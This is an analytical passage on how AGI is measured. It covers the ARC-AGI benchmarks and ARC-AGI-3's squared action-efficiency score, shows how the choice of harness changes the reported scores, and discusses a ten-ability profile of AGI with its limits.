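Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, so that he would have something he could measure. AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence", AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids with the same change, such as filling in every closed shape, and the solver must apply that change to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. Nearly every puzzle has a new rule, so stored answers don't help.

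*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as a response to systems that had beaten the first version by using far more computing power. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry a year later solved 91.25%. But the share of puzzles a system solves doesn't show how efficiently it solves them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared systems' costs and found that those with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

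ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, includes efficiency in its score. It consists of simple grid games with no instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, measures intelligence by how few actions a system needs to solve a game it has never seen. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

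The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. The square is there to penalise blind search. An earlier preview ranked agents by how many levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. As *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one of the preview's games. If it spent them all on a level that takes a person 100, the new rule would give it about 0.0001%.

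The square also makes the scores harder to interpret. A score of about 63% could mean that a system finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline or, if all levels counted equally, that it matched the baseline on 63% of levels and failed the rest. The baseline itself is unclear because descriptions of it differ. At the launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, later described it as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match.

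A more serious problem is that the score counts only actions, not computation. It also leaves out knowledge from training, which Chollet's formula would count against the model as priors. A model may learn a game in few moves because it already knows similar games.

Solving a puzzle in few actions doesn't prove that a model has had little experience with similar puzzles, and Claude Opus 5 may be an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed this model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and that its large gain on that benchmark could partly come from training on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it recognised them. In another,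 which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results don't prove that Anthropic trained on such games.

### The scores since March 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any frontier model, 0.37%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

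A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back the model's actions. It also determines what information the model retains between actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
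|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The later scores for the Standard harness come from Faisal's report in a small technology outlet. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the high scores. It doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, since Faisal gives the model 81.2% on the Standard harness. If these figures are right, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Fable 5.2 when both use the adapter, but well below it when both use the Standard harness.

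The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

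### Where the assessed system ends

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

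The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. Opus 5 earned its score on games that ARC Prize has not published, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness.

The adapter only lets the model use what it has already worked out. It contains nothing about the games, so it does not seem to supply the missing intelligence. In the Standard harness, the model is like a chess player who forgets after every move why she made it and has to rely on her notes. Her results would depend on her note-taking as well as her chess skill.

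Other harnesses do supply knowledge of the task. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The knowledge that solved the first game came largely from the people who built the harness, so it makes sense to leave such scores out of a measure of the model. Chollet similarly rules out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user. The adapter also meets Freeborn's conditions for counting bridge principles as part of the agent.

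It seems right, then, to count the adapter as part of the assessed system, as long as the score is credited to the model and the adapter together. This makes the comparison with people fairer, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. A low score on the Standard harness shows that a model depends on a certain kind of memory, which matters if the model will have to work without it.

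### Whether a high score shows understanding

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even when an AI could finish a game. Each game requires the player to work out new rules and a new goal quickly, so a system that only responds to familiar cues would not do this well unless it had already learned very similar games.

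The records of how Astra played are better evidence of understanding than the score. Its notes used a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules that governed them and the order of the steps in its plans. In another harness, which let it run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Here the system itself builds a model and uses it to choose actions, so an investigator doesn't have to extract one. To test whether the notes guide its play, an experimenter could change one rule in them and see whether the next moves change to match.

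ARC-AGI-3 still measures how efficiently a system learns within a narrow range of tasks, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more general worry that such a benchmark may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas.

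### A profile of ten abilities

Another approach compares AI with people ability by ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities it lists come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. An AI can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and the total is its AGI score out of 100%.

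| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, but their scores show why a profile is more informative than a total. GPT-4 scored 8 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, as expected of a system that relies mostly on stored material. Its total of 27% doesn't show this pattern, since a system with modest scores in every area could get the same total.

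*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points because strength in one ability can make up for a complete lack of another. It proposes a score that also depends on how balanced the abilities are. One such score is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A system with 5.7 points for each ability would still score 57%, but GPT-5 would score zero because it got no points for storing long-term memories. That seems too harsh, since someone who can't form new memories after a brain injury may still reason well. A single number hides either such a gap or the system's other abilities, which is a good reason to publish all ten scores.

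The connection with human intelligence tests is also weaker than it looks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on research into human intelligence, where the term is already defined. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general ability behind this pattern *g*. A few tests can therefore indicate how well someone would do on many more. An AI system may not follow this pattern. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories would be a very unusual combination in an educated adult, so its good results on some tests are a weaker guide to its results on the rest than a person's would be.

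GPT-5's zero for storing memories also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system included a program that saved notes and retrieved them in later sessions, it might earn some of those points without any change to the model's parameters. A profile of scores therefore needs a description of the harness, just as a single score does.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scale measures breadth only across abilities that people have. A bat's echolocation would add nothing to its score, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure would count it wherever it brought a reward. The scale also measures what a system can do when given a task, and according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, definitions of this kind leave open whether AGI requires anything more. A system that tracks its environment without understanding it could do well on general knowledge, where it may be enough to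 link a question with a stored answer. It would probably do badly on reasoning problems, but only if they were new to it. Even perfect scores on every ability would not show whether the system had a connected understanding of a subject or a large collection of narrow rules.
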